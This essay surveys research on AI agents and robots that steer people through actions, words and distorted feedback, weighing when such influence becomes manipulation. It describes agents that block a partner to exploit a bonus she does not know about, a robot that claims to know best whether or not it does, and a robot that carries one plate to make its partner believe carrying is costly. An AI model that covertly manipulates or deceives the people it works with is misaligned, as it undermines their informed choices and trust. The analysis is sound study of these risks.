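The defender could also say that indifference is a failing only in something capable of caring, and that we don't fault a thermostat for being indifferent to our comfort. That may be right about blame, but the pupil's situation is the same whether or not the agent can be blamed.

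The most promising reply appeals to why the developer chose the objective. If she chose it because it rewards methods that reveal reasons, and she ruled out methods that don't, then concern for reasons does help to explain what the agent does. The defence fails if she would also release a version that used flashing lights and scored equally well. This reply also sensibly places responsibility on the developer. The Cardiff post calls the algorithm the manipulator, but it says companies should take precautions before they release one.

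### Four things to measure

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions on which notions of manipulation differ and reviews ways to measure each. The paper is mainly about systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting them to.

The first is *incentive*. A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so increases its reward in training. One can check for this by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, with arrows running from the system's decisions, through whatever they affect, to its reward. The incentive exists if a path runs through the person's beliefs or preferences. The planner of Tian and colleagues has such a path, through the partner's internal model. Drawing the diagram is the hard part, since it may be unclear where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin. A system with an incentive also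 doesn't necessarily act on it, since it may have had too little training to discover how.

That is why Carroll and colleagues add *intent*, in a sense that doesn't require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Under one definition they review, a system intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and rated none of them higher in expected value. This is fairly easy to check for a planner, whose model and objective we can inspect. A language model's picture of the world is hidden in its weights, but we can change how its actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.

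*Covertness* is how far a person is unaware of the way a system is trying to change her. Researchers can ask her, but she may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt her to say yes. A rougher measure is how well she understands the system, for instance whether she can predict what it will do next. The drone that Sagheb and colleagues rewarded for keeping people uncertain would rate as covert on this measure, even though everyone could see it.

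On one definition, an action *harms* someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. The difficulty is deciding what would have happened instead. We can't assume she would have stayed as she was at the start, because people change anyway, often for the better. In the altered route game, insisting on B leaves the partner with 32 points, 18 fewer than going along with A. But an agent that chose its routes by tossing a coin would leave her with at most 25 on average, so compared with that, insisting on B benefits her. Going along with A is the fairer comparison here, because the agent could have done so and chose not to for its own gain.

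A system can meet some of the four measures and not others, and no single measure defines manipulation. A system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive to do so. Changing the incentives is still the most useful intervention, because a designer can do it before anyone interacts with the agent.

### When manipulation is wrong

Almost everyone thinks the consequences can sometimes justify manipulation. Most people would want an interrogator to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, for example.

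A milder view is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but can be outweighed. The objection to the adviser's lie rests on this view. The interrogator may still manipulate, but he should use an honest method if an equally good one is available. A third view is that manipulation is only *presumptively* wrong, and that in situations that cancel the presumption it isn't wrong at all. For example, a footballer who feints to the left does the defender no wrong. Marcia Baron combines these views. She holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, that some situations cancel it, and that when it isn't cancelled, a strong enough reason can still outweigh the wrong.

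Others think manipulation is morally neutral. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that it isn't even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. In his book, he points to the small manipulations that ease social life, such as calming an insecure guest without giving her any reasons. Gorin also denies that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. His example is a doctor who words the options so that a severely depressed patient will make the choice she would endorse when well.

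Much of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of manipulation. A presumption against manipulation is easy to defend if the term means leading people into mistakes, but hard to defend if it includes calming a guest or, as on Klenk's account, a tutor that gives correct explanations because they work. Baron's view seems best for the narrower definitions, since it explains why the feint is harmless and why the interrogator should still prefer honesty. An agent can use the footballer's excuse only if its partner has joined a game whose rules allow feints.

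Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation can be wrong: it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and never just because it is manipulation. Her view suggests looking for the specific fault in each case. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) treats influence as acceptable unless something makes it wrong, and groups the possible faults under five headings.

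| Heading | Influence may be unethical if |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | the person isn't fully aware of the intent behind it; she isn't fully aware of the means |
| Harm | it causes harm |
| Agency | it removes options; it attaches costs or offers to them; it occurs without consent; it bypasses reason; she can't resist it |
| Privacy | it breaks an assumed agreement about her personal information; it involves mass surveillance |
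| Exogeneity | it serves other interests over her own; it gives one group power over another |

The word "may" is important because acceptable acts can have the same features. A surgeon's cut does harm, a salary is a conditional offer, and people who follow a recipe give up some agency to make the cake they want. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also accept that the reasons overlap and that the list is incomplete. It is most useful as a set of questions about a design. One of these, which definitions of manipulation mostly leave out, is how the agent uses personal information. An agent that models how its partner learns has a record of her habits and weaknesses, which she may have let it collect for another purpose. None of the twelve reasons concerns whether she can later undo the agent's effect on her.

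### Three cases

The table applies four of the accounts to an agent that gets in its partner's way so that she will change course, a robot that exaggerates a learner's errors, and a game opponent that secretly lets the player win.

| | Covert influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blocks the way | no, she can see it | no, unless it is bluffing | yes, if she can still get past at some cost | yes, if it blocks her only because that works |
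| Robot exaggerates errors | yes, unless she knows | yes, if she takes the errors at face value | no | no, if the aim is to help her notice a real fault |
| Opponent lets her win | yes | yes, she thinks she earned it | no | yes, if the aim is only to keep her playing |

Under Barnhill's version of trickery, the robot's exaggeration is less likely to count as manipulation if it helps the learner, since false beliefs about her errors might then be in her interest. The entries in the last column depend on why someone chose the method, which an observer can't tell from the behaviour. Telling the partner what is going on would change the first two columns for the robot and the opponent, but it wouldn't relieve the pressure on someone whose way the agent is blocking, because she already knows about it.

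## Steering through actions instead of words

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) trained agents to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, including one that gets in its partner's way so that she will change course. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. Each delivery earns 20 points, and they make as many as they can before time runs out. At every step, a player can stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of her. Neither player can speak, so the agent can influence its partner only through its actions.

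### A bonus the partner doesn't know about

*Overcooked* has simple rules, and people usually choose good strategies for it, which leaves an agent little to improve. Hong and colleagues therefore created tasks in which only the agent had the full scoring rules. In one, a soup counted double if the human delivered it, and in others, if it contained only tomatoes.

The agents learned by *offline reinforcement learning*: they used a fixed set of recordings of pairs of humans to learn how to maximise reward, without practising on people or in a simulator. For each of the first two kitchens, the recordings included 20 games under the ordinary rules and five in which one player earned a small bonus, unknown to her partner, for moving ingredients to the counters. The researchers then rescored all the games by the rules of the task they were studying. None of the games showed a player influencing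 her partner effectively, but the method can combine parts of different games. For example, if a player leaves a plate on a counter in one game and someone picks up a nearby plate in another, the agent can learn that leaving a plate near its partner will probably get her to use it.

One of the trained agents did this in the kitchen where the human's deliveries counted double. It left a plate on the counter near its human partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped the onion she was carrying and plated the soup that was ready.

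Blocking is harder to learn because it wastes time unless the partner is heading for the onions, so Hong and colleagues added a component that reads the last four states of the game and learns to predict what the partner will do next. They also recorded new games in two more open kitchens. The player in the agent's role knew that tomato soups counted double, while her partner knew only that she was missing some information. These players did try to influence each other, so this agent had examples to learn from. In one game, the agent stood between its partner and the onions until it inferred that she was no longer going for them, then went back to its own work.

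Ten people played with the agents, and each agent played 30 games of 400 steps in each kitchen. In the first two kitchens, the offline agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recorded players, and its lead was larger when its partner didn't know about the bonus. In the two open kitchens, the agent that modelled its partner's strategy did best. If the ten people shared the games equally, each played only three with a given agent in a given kitchen. The results show that the method can work with real people, but the sample is too small to estimate how many people it would work on.

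A higher score might also mean only that the agent cooks well. The games with the plate and the onions are more direct evidence of influence, but they are single examples that the researchers picked.

Hong and colleagues don't report whether anyone warned the ten participants that they lacked the information about the bonus, as the partners in the recorded tomato games had been warned. Someone who knows that her partner has extra information can treat an odd move as a clue. Without the warning, she would more naturally conclude that the program is bad at walking around people.

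The experiments also measured points, not what people learned. In the kitchen with the plate, the researchers assumed that the partner's way of playing stays fixed and that the agent only puts her in situations where she responds differently. So the plate changes what she does next but needn't cause lasting adaptation. Blocking is meant to change her strategy, but nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the game.

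### Does blocking bypass her reasoning?

A simple argument against the agent that stands in front of the onions is that blocking a person's path bypasses her reasoning. Legitimate influence offers her reasons she can assess, and blocking her offers none.

An influence that offers no reasons bypasses reason by definition, so the claim about blocking is enough to establish the conclusion. The premise about legitimate influence is needed only to support the further claim that the agent did something wrong.

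That premise is too strong if "reasons" means arguments or evidence. A nurse lays out instruments in the order the surgeon will need them, and the surgeon picks up the nearest one. A father puts the scissors on a high shelf. Neither argues for anything, and few people would object. Similarly, the plate on the counter changes what the partner does next without telling her anything about the scoring, and she seems to have no grounds for complaint.

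The plate does seem to offer a reason, because the soup is ready and a plate is now within reach. But if we can offer someone a reason by changing her surroundings so that something else becomes worth doing, then the blocking agent offers one too. With the onions out of reach, she has a perfectly good reason to pick up a tomato. The argument therefore depends on using "reasons" in two senses, since legitimate influence doesn't always offer reasons in the narrow sense, and blocking does offer them in the broad sense.

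When the partner finds the agent in her way, as far as she can tell, onion soup and tomato soup are both worth 20 points. Walking around the agent takes several steps and the tomatoes are close by, so switching to tomato soup is sensible, and she can work this out for herself. The agent has not bypassed her reasoning about how to make soup quickly.

However, the agent withholds its own reason for wanting her to switch to tomatoes, which is that tomato soup counts double. She switches because the agent has made the onions hard to reach. Once it steps aside, that reason disappears and, given what she knows, she should go back to onions. She never gets to consider the fact that would justify using tomatoes for the whole game.

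This mismatch seems a better objection than bypassing, and it explains why the plate is less troubling than the blocking. The partner plates the soup because it is ready and somebody has to deliver it. That reason is true and adequate whether or not her deliveries earn a bonus. She is missing a fact in that game too, but she doesn't need it to understand what she is doing.

### Four effects of the same action

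Blocking can also have more than one kind of effect, which the argument doesn't account for. Standing in front of the onions can change the partner's options, give her evidence, build a habit or communicate something to her, and may do several of these at once.

It changes her options, because onions now take longer to fetch, but it does not impair her judgement. That leaves the question of whether she is better or worse off.

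The blocking could also be evidence, because a partner that keeps going out of its way to stop her reaching the onions may know something about them. She can learn quite a lot from this behaviour if she knows that the agent has the complete scoring rules and shares her score, but almost nothing if she thinks it is clumsy. An agent that earned points of its own for tomatoes would block her in the same way, so she can't tell from the blocking alone whether tomatoes are better for the team or only for the agent.

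After enough blocked trips, she may head for the tomatoes without thinking about it. That would be conditioning, and it would be much more convincing to say that the robot had bypassed her reason. The tower-building robot of Parekh and colleagues relied on a similar habit, spacing out the blocks to exploit stacking rules that participants already followed. When the blocks were close together, people made random or personal choices. The spacing gave them no reason to prefer one tower to another. This is a clearer case of bypassing reason than the blocked onions, even though nobody stood in the participants' way, so how gentle an influence feels is a poor guide to whether it gives someone anything to assess.

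We could find out which of these effects occurred by letting the partner play afterwards with someone who never blocks her. If the agent had only changed her options, she would return to onions at once. If she had taken its behaviour as evidence, she would stay with tomatoes until she learned that onions were worth more, then switch, and she could probably explain both decisions. If she had formed a habit, she would keep drifting towards the tomatoes for a while even after learning this.

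Communicating openly differs from all of these, because it works only if she realises that the agent is trying to tell her something.

### Showing someone, and letting her see

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished showing someone something from merely letting her see it. Suppose you want your flatmate to know the milk has gone off. You can leave the carton open on the table, where she will smell it, or you can hold it out to her. She gets the same evidence either way. But when you hold it out, she also knows you want her to notice something, and she can ask what it is, tell you it smells fine, or blame you later if you were playing a trick. If you leave it on the table, she may never realise you were involved.

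The blocking agent is closer to the person who leaves the milk out. It acts in plain view, but does nothing to prompt its partner to ask what it means. Suppose it instead picked up a tomato, waited until she was facing it, carried the tomato to the pot and came back to stand by the tomatoes. She still wouldn't know about the bonus, but she could guess that the agent was making a suggestion. She could also ignore it without losing anything, because the onions would still be within reach.

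Teachers use actions in this way all the time. A tennis coach who demonstrates a serve slows it down and tosses the ball too high. This would be a bad serve in a match, but it is a good demonstration, because the pupil understands that the coach is doing it for her benefit and works out which parts to copy. Someone who sees the same serve from the next court, and takes it for the coach's normal one, may copy the high toss as well. The movement is identical, and only the second person ends up with a false belief about serving. A *communicative demonstration* therefore needs the learner to know that it is one. (The same is true of a robot that exaggerates a learner's errors.)

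Robots can also move in ways that make their intent easier to read. Parekh and colleagues describe *legible* motion as motion that exaggerates the robot's intent, and they note that other researchers have connected it with influencing people. For example, a robot arm reaching for the left of two cups can swing out to the left at the start, so that the person beside it knows early which cup to leave alone. The detour takes a little more time, but it influences her by giving her true information while she can still use it.

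Legible motion is limited as a way of teaching because it helps her predict what the robot will do, but not judge whether the robot has chosen well. An arm that clearly signals that it is reaching for the left-hand cup gives her no reason to think that cup is the right one. A designer could also deceive her by having the arm make the same exaggerated swing toward a cup it isn't going to pick up. It matters whether the exaggeration matches the robot's plan and whether knowing its purpose would spoil the effect. Legible motion would work just as well if someone explained it to her beforehand, but the spacing of the blocks might not, since a participant who knew what it was for could decide to build a different tower.

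### Turning a table

Hong and colleagues' agent couldn't talk. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment that compared words with actions directly, using a robot that could talk. A person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. The robot can detect the exit accurately only if it faces the door, because its sensor points forward. Someone who doesn't know this may well prefer to face the door herself, and the researchers encouraged participants to do so by telling them that the table was already turned slightly in that direction.

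*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes an online experiment in which participants clicked buttons and watched videos of the robot. When a participant and the robot tried to turn the table in opposite directions, the table didn't move. The researchers recruited 200 people and kept 151, excluding those who preferred the robot's arrangement from the start, failed an attention check, or gave incomplete data. All three versions of the robot tried to turn the table their own way, and two could also speak.

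| What the robot could do | Participants who switched to its arrangement | Trust, compared with actions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Act only | 60% | |
| Act, or say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% | not shown to be equivalent |
| Act, or give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | equivalent |

The command did significantly better than either alternative, but the difference between 60 and 79 percent was not statistically significant. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the researchers concluded that claiming to know best had failed to preserve trust. This conclusion is a little stronger than their result supports, because failing to show that two ratings are equivalent doesn't show that one is lower.

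Everyone who worked with the robot that gave a command switched, even though the command contained no reason. This is weak evidence against giving reasons, because "I think I know the best way" is hardly a reason either. It asks the participant to defer to the robot and gives her nothing to check. Several participants resented or doubted it, and one wondered whether the robot knew a better way or was "programmed to oppose me". Dropping "I think" to make the robot sound more confident raised the share who switched to 90 percent, but the improvement was not significant, and people still questioned whether the robot was telling the truth.

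In a follow-up in the journal version, the robot gave a real explanation, saying that it needed to be able to see the door with its forward-facing camera, and participants were significantly more likely to adapt. The explanation connects a fact about the robot to the task, and participants can see in the picture which way the robot is facing. The researchers contrast their robot's vaguer claim with the messages in an earlier driving study by Koo and colleagues. Messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead," which drivers can check by looking, improved people's driving, while messages that only described what the car was doing made it worse.

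Unlike pushing the table, the command also let participants know that the robot wanted something, which is Grice's point about holding out the milk. A participant who sees the robot silently turn the table the wrong way may think it has malfunctioned. After the command, some participants supplied the reason themselves. One wrote, correctly, that the robot "wanted to see the doorway", and another wrote that it was easier for a person to move than for the robot. So an open request can prompt someone to look for a reason even when none is given, provided she assumes there is one. That assumption also makes commands risky, because people would presumably look for a good reason behind a bad command too.

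An agent can communicate openly and still steer someone without engaging their reason. The robot's planner treats its claim to know best as a way of raising the person's adaptability, or readiness to give way, and it makes the claim when it estimates that adaptability is low. The calculation doesn't include whether the claim is true. To measure how well the claim worked, the researchers had participants do the task twice. In the second round, the robot first said it knew the best way, then insisted on whichever arrangement the pair had *not* ended up with in the first. If the first round had ended with the robot facing the door, the robot now insisted on the worse arrangement. Most participants became very adaptable after hearing the claim.

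### Holding out and giving way

The robot insisted only for a limited time. In the researchers' simulations, finishing with the robot facing the door earned a reward of 20, finishing the other way earned 15, and each step of delay reduced the reward by a tenth. If the rest of the job takes equally long either way, the better arrangement is still worth more after two steps of disagreement (20 × 0.9² = 16.2). After a third, it is worth only about 14.6, less than the 15 the robot would have earned by giving way at the start. How long the robot holds out also depends on its estimate of how likely its partner is to switch.

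The researchers wanted the robot to give way so that people would go on trusting it. In pilot studies, people who couldn't get a robot to adapt lost trust in it and hesitated to work with it again. But the reward in these simulations doesn't include trust, and the robot gives way because holding out wastes time. Preserving trust and saving time lead to the same behaviour here, but they would lead to different behaviour if delay reduced the reward only slightly. A robot that lost only one percent of the reward per step could hold out for 28 steps before the better arrangement was worth less than 15, and a person who had spent those steps pulling against it would probably trust it less.

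### When the agent could have told her

Suppose the agent in the kitchen could display the message "Tomato soups count double." Her partner could read it in a second and would then know the fact the agent is acting on. If the message would change the partner's mind, the agent has no need to block her. If she would still carry on with onions, blocking her overrides a fully informed decision. Either way, it is hard to justify blocking her without telling her first.

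This argument depends on the agent having time to speak, which it often doesn't. Hong and colleagues describe an autonomous car that detects a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked vehicle and wants the drivers behind it to be careful. If it brakes sharply, an aggressive driver may swing out and overtake, but the others are more likely to slow down too if it slows gradually. This case differs from a bonus that applies for the whole game because there is no time to explain, almost every driver would accept the reason, and they will see the pedestrian for themselves a few seconds later.

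Talking also has drawbacks. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* cites research on human teams in which speaking and listening took time and attention, and suggests that a team may do better to switch to touch once its members share an understanding of the task. But this supports explaining first and pushing afterwards, because once the participant knows that the robot needs to see the door, a tug on the table reminds her of something she has already had the chance to question.

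Steering is harder when she doesn't believe what the agent tells her. The researchers suggest that in repeated tasks it may be better to let her watch the robot fail to find the exit than to try to change her preference during the task. That would be slower, but it would give her evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's word. The failure has to be real, because a robot that missed the door on purpose would be staging the lesson, as Emile's tutor did in the wood.

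Sometimes an agent has no fact it could tell its partner to justify its choice. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, participants chose which of two bottles they wanted a robot arm to fetch, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better one in the robot's objective. This stood in for a real difference, such as one bottle being heavier, but the participants' bottles were placed symmetrically, and the arm had nothing true it could have told them in favour of its choice. The researchers warned participants that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. With that warning, participants could recognise the arm's detour as a disagreement rather than a fault, but it didn't help them decide who was right.

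Hong and colleagues also deliberately kept the people in their kitchens from knowing about the bonus, in order to study influence. They describe the idea of improving people's behaviour as a "double-edged sword". An experiment on influence needs the agent to know something the person doesn't. A developer who builds a kitchen robot for sale has no such need, and should have the robot tell people what it knows wherever telling them is enough.

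Training alone won't make an agent explain itself before it blocks its partner. A planner that can both speak and act, like the one for the table, chooses whichever has the higher expected reward. If blocking takes one step fewer than explaining, it will block, and if a vague claim to know best works as well as the truth about the camera, its reward doesn't favor the truth. A designer who wants the agent to explain first has to build that in, for example by forbidding it to obstruct its partner before telling her why, unless there is no time to explain.

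## Robots that teach with distorted feedback

Telling someone a fact isn't always enough to teach her a skill. A person steering an unfamiliar robot arm can be told that it lags to the left and still miss her target, because she has to learn how much to correct and when. Tian and colleagues built an arm that briefly exaggerates its lag, giving its partner false evidence so that she comes to an accurate belief about the arm sooner.

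### An arm that exaggerates its lag

Participants controlled the arm by pointing with an index finger in front of a webcam, and tried to guide its hand to four targets that formed a diamond on a table. They first practised with the arm behaving normally. The researchers then used software to make the arm lag in one of two directions, as if it had a slightly faulty motor.

Twelve people learned to control these arms without help, and the researchers used the recordings to fit a model of how people learn. Ten others took part in the main study. Each did three trials of about a minute alone, using an arm that lagged in one direction, and three with a teaching robot, using an arm that lagged in the other. The order varied, and everyone practised with the normal arm again between conditions so that what they learned in one would be less likely to affect the other.

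In the teaching condition, half of each movement came from the participant's command and half from the robot's. At first the robot used its half to push the arm further off course in the direction of the lag. Later the two commands came to match. Participants gave commands significantly closer to the best ones for that arm when they worked with the teaching robot (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). But their ratings of how well they performed (p = 0.689) and how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299) didn't differ significantly between conditions. Tian and colleagues suggest that people spent too little time with each robot to feel the difference.

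The robot contributed half of every movement, and Tian and colleagues report no later test in which participants controlled the arm alone. So the study shows that people gave better commands while the robot was involved, which is only indirect evidence that they had learned how the arm behaves.

### Is a helpful exaggeration deceptive?

Suppose the arm drifts 2 cm to the left on every movement, and its operator expects no drift. After each movement, she closes a quarter of the gap between what she expected and what she saw. With an unaltered arm, she needs eight movements before her estimate passes 1.75 cm. If the robot doubles the drift to 4 cm, she reaches 1.75 cm in two. But the exaggeration has to end in time for her to learn the true drift. A third exaggerated movement would take her estimate to 2.3 cm, and if the robot never stopped, she would end up expecting 4 cm.

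The robot has a reason to end it. In the simulations where Tian and colleagues had a robot teach people about its physics, the robot earned at each step

reward = −(her internal model − the true model)² − (the command carried out − her command)²

The robot loses points while the learner misunderstands the arm and whenever it alters her commands, so once she understands the arm, it does best to leave her commands alone. It mostly did so. The exception was with a simulated learner who ignored small discrepancies. She never quite reached the true model of the arm, so the robot kept altering her commands.

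A robot can't observe what a real person believes, so it needs a model of how that person learns to decide when to stop exaggerating. The arm in the user study used one average model for everybody, so it could exaggerate for too long with a quick learner or stop too early with a slow one.

Whether the early movements count as deception depends partly on what the human partner assumes about them. In a similar debate about experiments on people, the economist John Hey held that telling participants something false is deception, but leaving something out is not. *The Costs of Deception* (2002) raises the question of what happens if the omission leads participants to fall back on default assumptions. The arm can mislead its partner in this way. Nobody tells her anything false, but if she sees the arm drift 4 cm, she will naturally assume that it drifts 4 cm by itself. The model of learning that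 Tian and colleagues use even assumes she thinks the robot is contributing nothing.

If she doesn't know about the robot's half, the exaggeration deceives her, even if her final belief is accurate, because it gives her false evidence that she takes at face value. If she does know, it is closer to the tennis coach's overly high toss. Tian and colleagues don't say what they told participants.

A designer could easily have the arm announce that it will exaggerate its drift at first. This might slow the lesson, because she could discount what she sees. But some of the learning may not depend on what she thinks is happening. *Agents’ awareness of visuo-motor incongruency determines changes in haptic sensitivity* reports recent experiments in which people adjusted their movements to a mismatch between hand and display even when they didn't notice it.

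### Making errors look bigger

The arm exaggerated its own fault, but movement researchers have more often exaggerated the learner's mistakes, a technique called *error augmentation*. In *Visuomotor Learning Enhanced by Augmenting Instantaneous Trajectory Error Feedback during Reaching*, Patton, Wei and colleagues (2013) had 16 healthy adults reach for targets 10 cm away while a screen hid their arms. A dot showed where the hand was, but the researchers rotated its path by 30 degrees, so everyone had to learn to compensate for a dot that veered left when they moved straight ahead.

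One of the four groups saw only this rotation. For two other groups, the researchers also multiplied every deviation from a straight line, by 2 in one group and by 3.1 in the other. For the last group, they added a constant amount equal to each person's average error when first exposed to the rotation. They removed the extra distortion on one movement in eight, which let them compare all four groups on the same task, a kind of check that the robot arm study lacked.

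Doubling the errors made people learn faster. Most of their error disappeared within about 29 movements (the time constant of their learning), compared with 45 for the group that saw only the rotation. (The paper's table gives 33 and 51.) The group with the constant addition reduced its error the most, by 22.7 mm against 17.5 mm. But final errors didn't differ significantly between groups, so the study doesn't show that exaggeration made anyone more accurate in the end. With four people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference.

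When a robot multiplies a learner's error, the distortion disappears once she moves straight, because there is no error left to multiply. Adding a constant error could lead her to overcorrect, because she would still see an error after she had stopped making one. Patton and colleagues saw no sign of overcorrection, but they suggest withdrawing the addition if a learner goes past the goal.

The factor of 3.1 came from earlier work, which found that people correct about 32 percent of an error on their next attempt. If an error looks 3.1 times as large, they should in theory correct all of it in one attempt. But this group learned no faster than the group without augmentation. Its members became more cautious within the first few movements, as if they had stopped taking such large errors seriously. An agent that exaggerates too much may lose its influence even if its partner never realizes that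 it is exaggerating.

*Error Fields*, a more recent paper on robotic training, describes the benefits found across many tasks as mild. The evidence from patients is also modest. *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* reviews one trial in which 28 people with long-standing effects of a stroke practised reaching for two weeks. By the end, those who trained with exaggerated errors had improved no more than the others. A week later they had kept more of their improvement, but it is unclear whether the difference was statistically significant.

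### Hiding how hard a patient is working

In rehabilitation, researchers have also distorted feedback to make people do more than they think. Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky point out that patients may hold back out of habit, fear of failure or a belief that the exercise is too hard. If a patient presses against a robot while watching a display that understates her force, she has to press harder to reach the same mark.

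Distorted feedback also changes how hard the exercise feels. In *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation*, Fagan, Matsuoka and Klatzky (2003) distorted the displayed force by 7 to 22 percent and asked people to rate their effort. The ratings followed the displayed force rather than the force people actually produced. In *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired*, Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2004) used larger distortions to get elderly people to increase their force by 72.5 percent and one person with a motor impairment to increase it by 97.7 percent.

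The researchers did not want patients to notice the distortion. In *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion*, Brewer, Fagan and colleagues (2005) measured how much they could distort the display before people detected it. In *Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment*, Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006) describe manipulating movements "without patients' knowledge". This is clearly covert influence, and it bypasses the patient's reason because she decides how hard to press by looking at the display and cannot tell that it is wrong.

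Distorted feedback may still help a patient. Brewer (2006), in *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment*, tried a game-like version of it with three people who had had strokes or brain injuries. All three performed better than the assessment at the start of each session predicted, and had better function afterwards. But three patients are too few to show how much the distortion contributed, since repeated exercise could have helped them anyway.

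The patient's hand may improve, but she finishes the session believing that she pressed less hard than she did, which could reinforce the low opinion of her abilities that made her hold back. A therapist could show her the real figures at the end, and she would learn that she can do more than she thought. She might then distrust the display next time, unless she had agreed to the method beforehand.

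### Deceptions that make software pleasanter

Designers of ordinary software mislead people too, usually without wanting to teach them anything. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines *benevolent deception* as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. A familiar example is a progress bar that fills smoothly while the computer's work stops and starts. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* gives an older example from the 1960s, when telephone exchanges sometimes connected callers to a wrong number and the callers blamed themselves.

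The definition is based on who benefits and doesn't consider whether the user ends up believing anything true. The caller was probably less annoyed than she would have been by a failed connection, but she went on thinking that she had misdialled. Such false beliefs can last. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) led some participants to believe that an AI was helping them with word puzzles, although nobody had such help. These participants expected to do better, and their expectations stayed high after the task. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this correlation doesn't show that the false belief helped them.

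| | What is false | For how long | What the person believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm exaggerates its lag | how far it drifts by itself | mostly the early movements | a better estimate of the lag, but perhaps no idea that the robot intervened |
| Display multiplies errors | the size of each error | until she stops making errors | a better sense of how to move |
| Display adds a constant error | where her hand went | until someone removes it | a better sense of how to move, if it ends in time |
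| Display understates force | how hard she pressed | throughout the exercise | too low an estimate of her strength, unless someone corrects it |
| Exchange misroutes a call | whose mistake it was | indefinitely | that she misdialled |
| Progress bar fills smoothly | how steadily the work is going | until the task finishes | nothing more accurate than before |

Only the first three use a falsehood to teach. In the other three, the benefit doesn't depend on the person learning anything true.

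### Choosing what to practise

An agent can also speed up learning without distorting anything. In *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) taught people to park a simulated car with a joystick and to write Balinese characters with a computer mouse or trackpad. Their program divides expert performances into short recurring pieces, or skills, such as a curved stroke or a stretch of reversing. It then looks for skills that an expert uses in a given situation but the student doesn't, and gives more weight to those that come early, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. It builds drills that combine the missing skills with the skills that usually accompany them.

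In studies with 25 people for writing and 20 for parking, students who practised separate skills improved about 40 percent more than students who practised the whole task. Drills chosen for each student added up to 25 percent more improvement, but their advantage over separate skills was marginally significant (p ≈ 0.06 for writing and 0.09 for parking). Randomly chosen drills were not significantly better than separate skills. The evidence for dividing the task into skills is stronger than the evidence for choosing drills for each student.

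Students who had practised individual parking drills tried to reverse into a space 53 percent of the time, as the expert would have, compared with 27 percent for the others. But parking students rated these drills as less helpful than practising separate skills, and the robot arm's pupils did not notice that they were doing better. An agent trained on its pupils' ratings might therefore drop the exercises that teach them most.

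Choosing what someone practises can still mislead them. A student who has spent an hour reversing may think that most parking spaces require it. But the car behaves the same way in the drill as in the test, so she can check this by parking in a few different spaces. A person whose arm drifts 4 cm can't tell how much of the drift comes from the real lag and how much from the robot's push. The robot could have taught in a similar way to the driving drill, by choosing targets where the lag matters most and letting the person see the lag at its true size.

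Extra signals can also make real errors more noticeable without misrepresenting them. In *Effect of Performance Feedback Timing on Motor Learning* (2025), people practising a surgical skill guided a ring along a curved wire. The handle vibrated when the ring touched the wire or left the path, and the ring changed colour according to how far they had turned it from the correct angle.

People may learn less when a robot corrects their movements for them. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics* (2025), forces that guided the surgeon's hands improved performance but made no significant difference to the learning curve.

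### The robot that carries one plate

The main argument against letting robots exaggerate is that a robot can use the same technique to keep its partner mistaken. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, imagine a person who asks a robot to bring two plates from the kitchen. It comes back with one, although it could easily have carried both. She assumes that it did what was best given the effort required of it, so she concludes that it finds plates hard to carry and fetches the second herself.

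Losey and Sadigh use *trust* to mean the person's assumption that the robot isn't choosing its actions to influence her. They work through a version with two trips. On each trip, either the person or the robot can carry up to two plates. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end. For each trip, they lose points equal to the square of the number of plates they carry, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

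If she knows the robot's costs, the robot carries two plates on each trip. It gets 2.4 points and she gets 4. If she doesn't know them but trusts the robot, it carries one plate on the first trip and then stops. She takes this as a sign that carrying has a high cost for the robot, and brings two plates on the second trip. The robot gets 2.8 points, she gets 2, and the table is one plate short. Even if she started out fairly sure that the robot's cost was low, she now estimates it at 0.43, more than twice the true figure.

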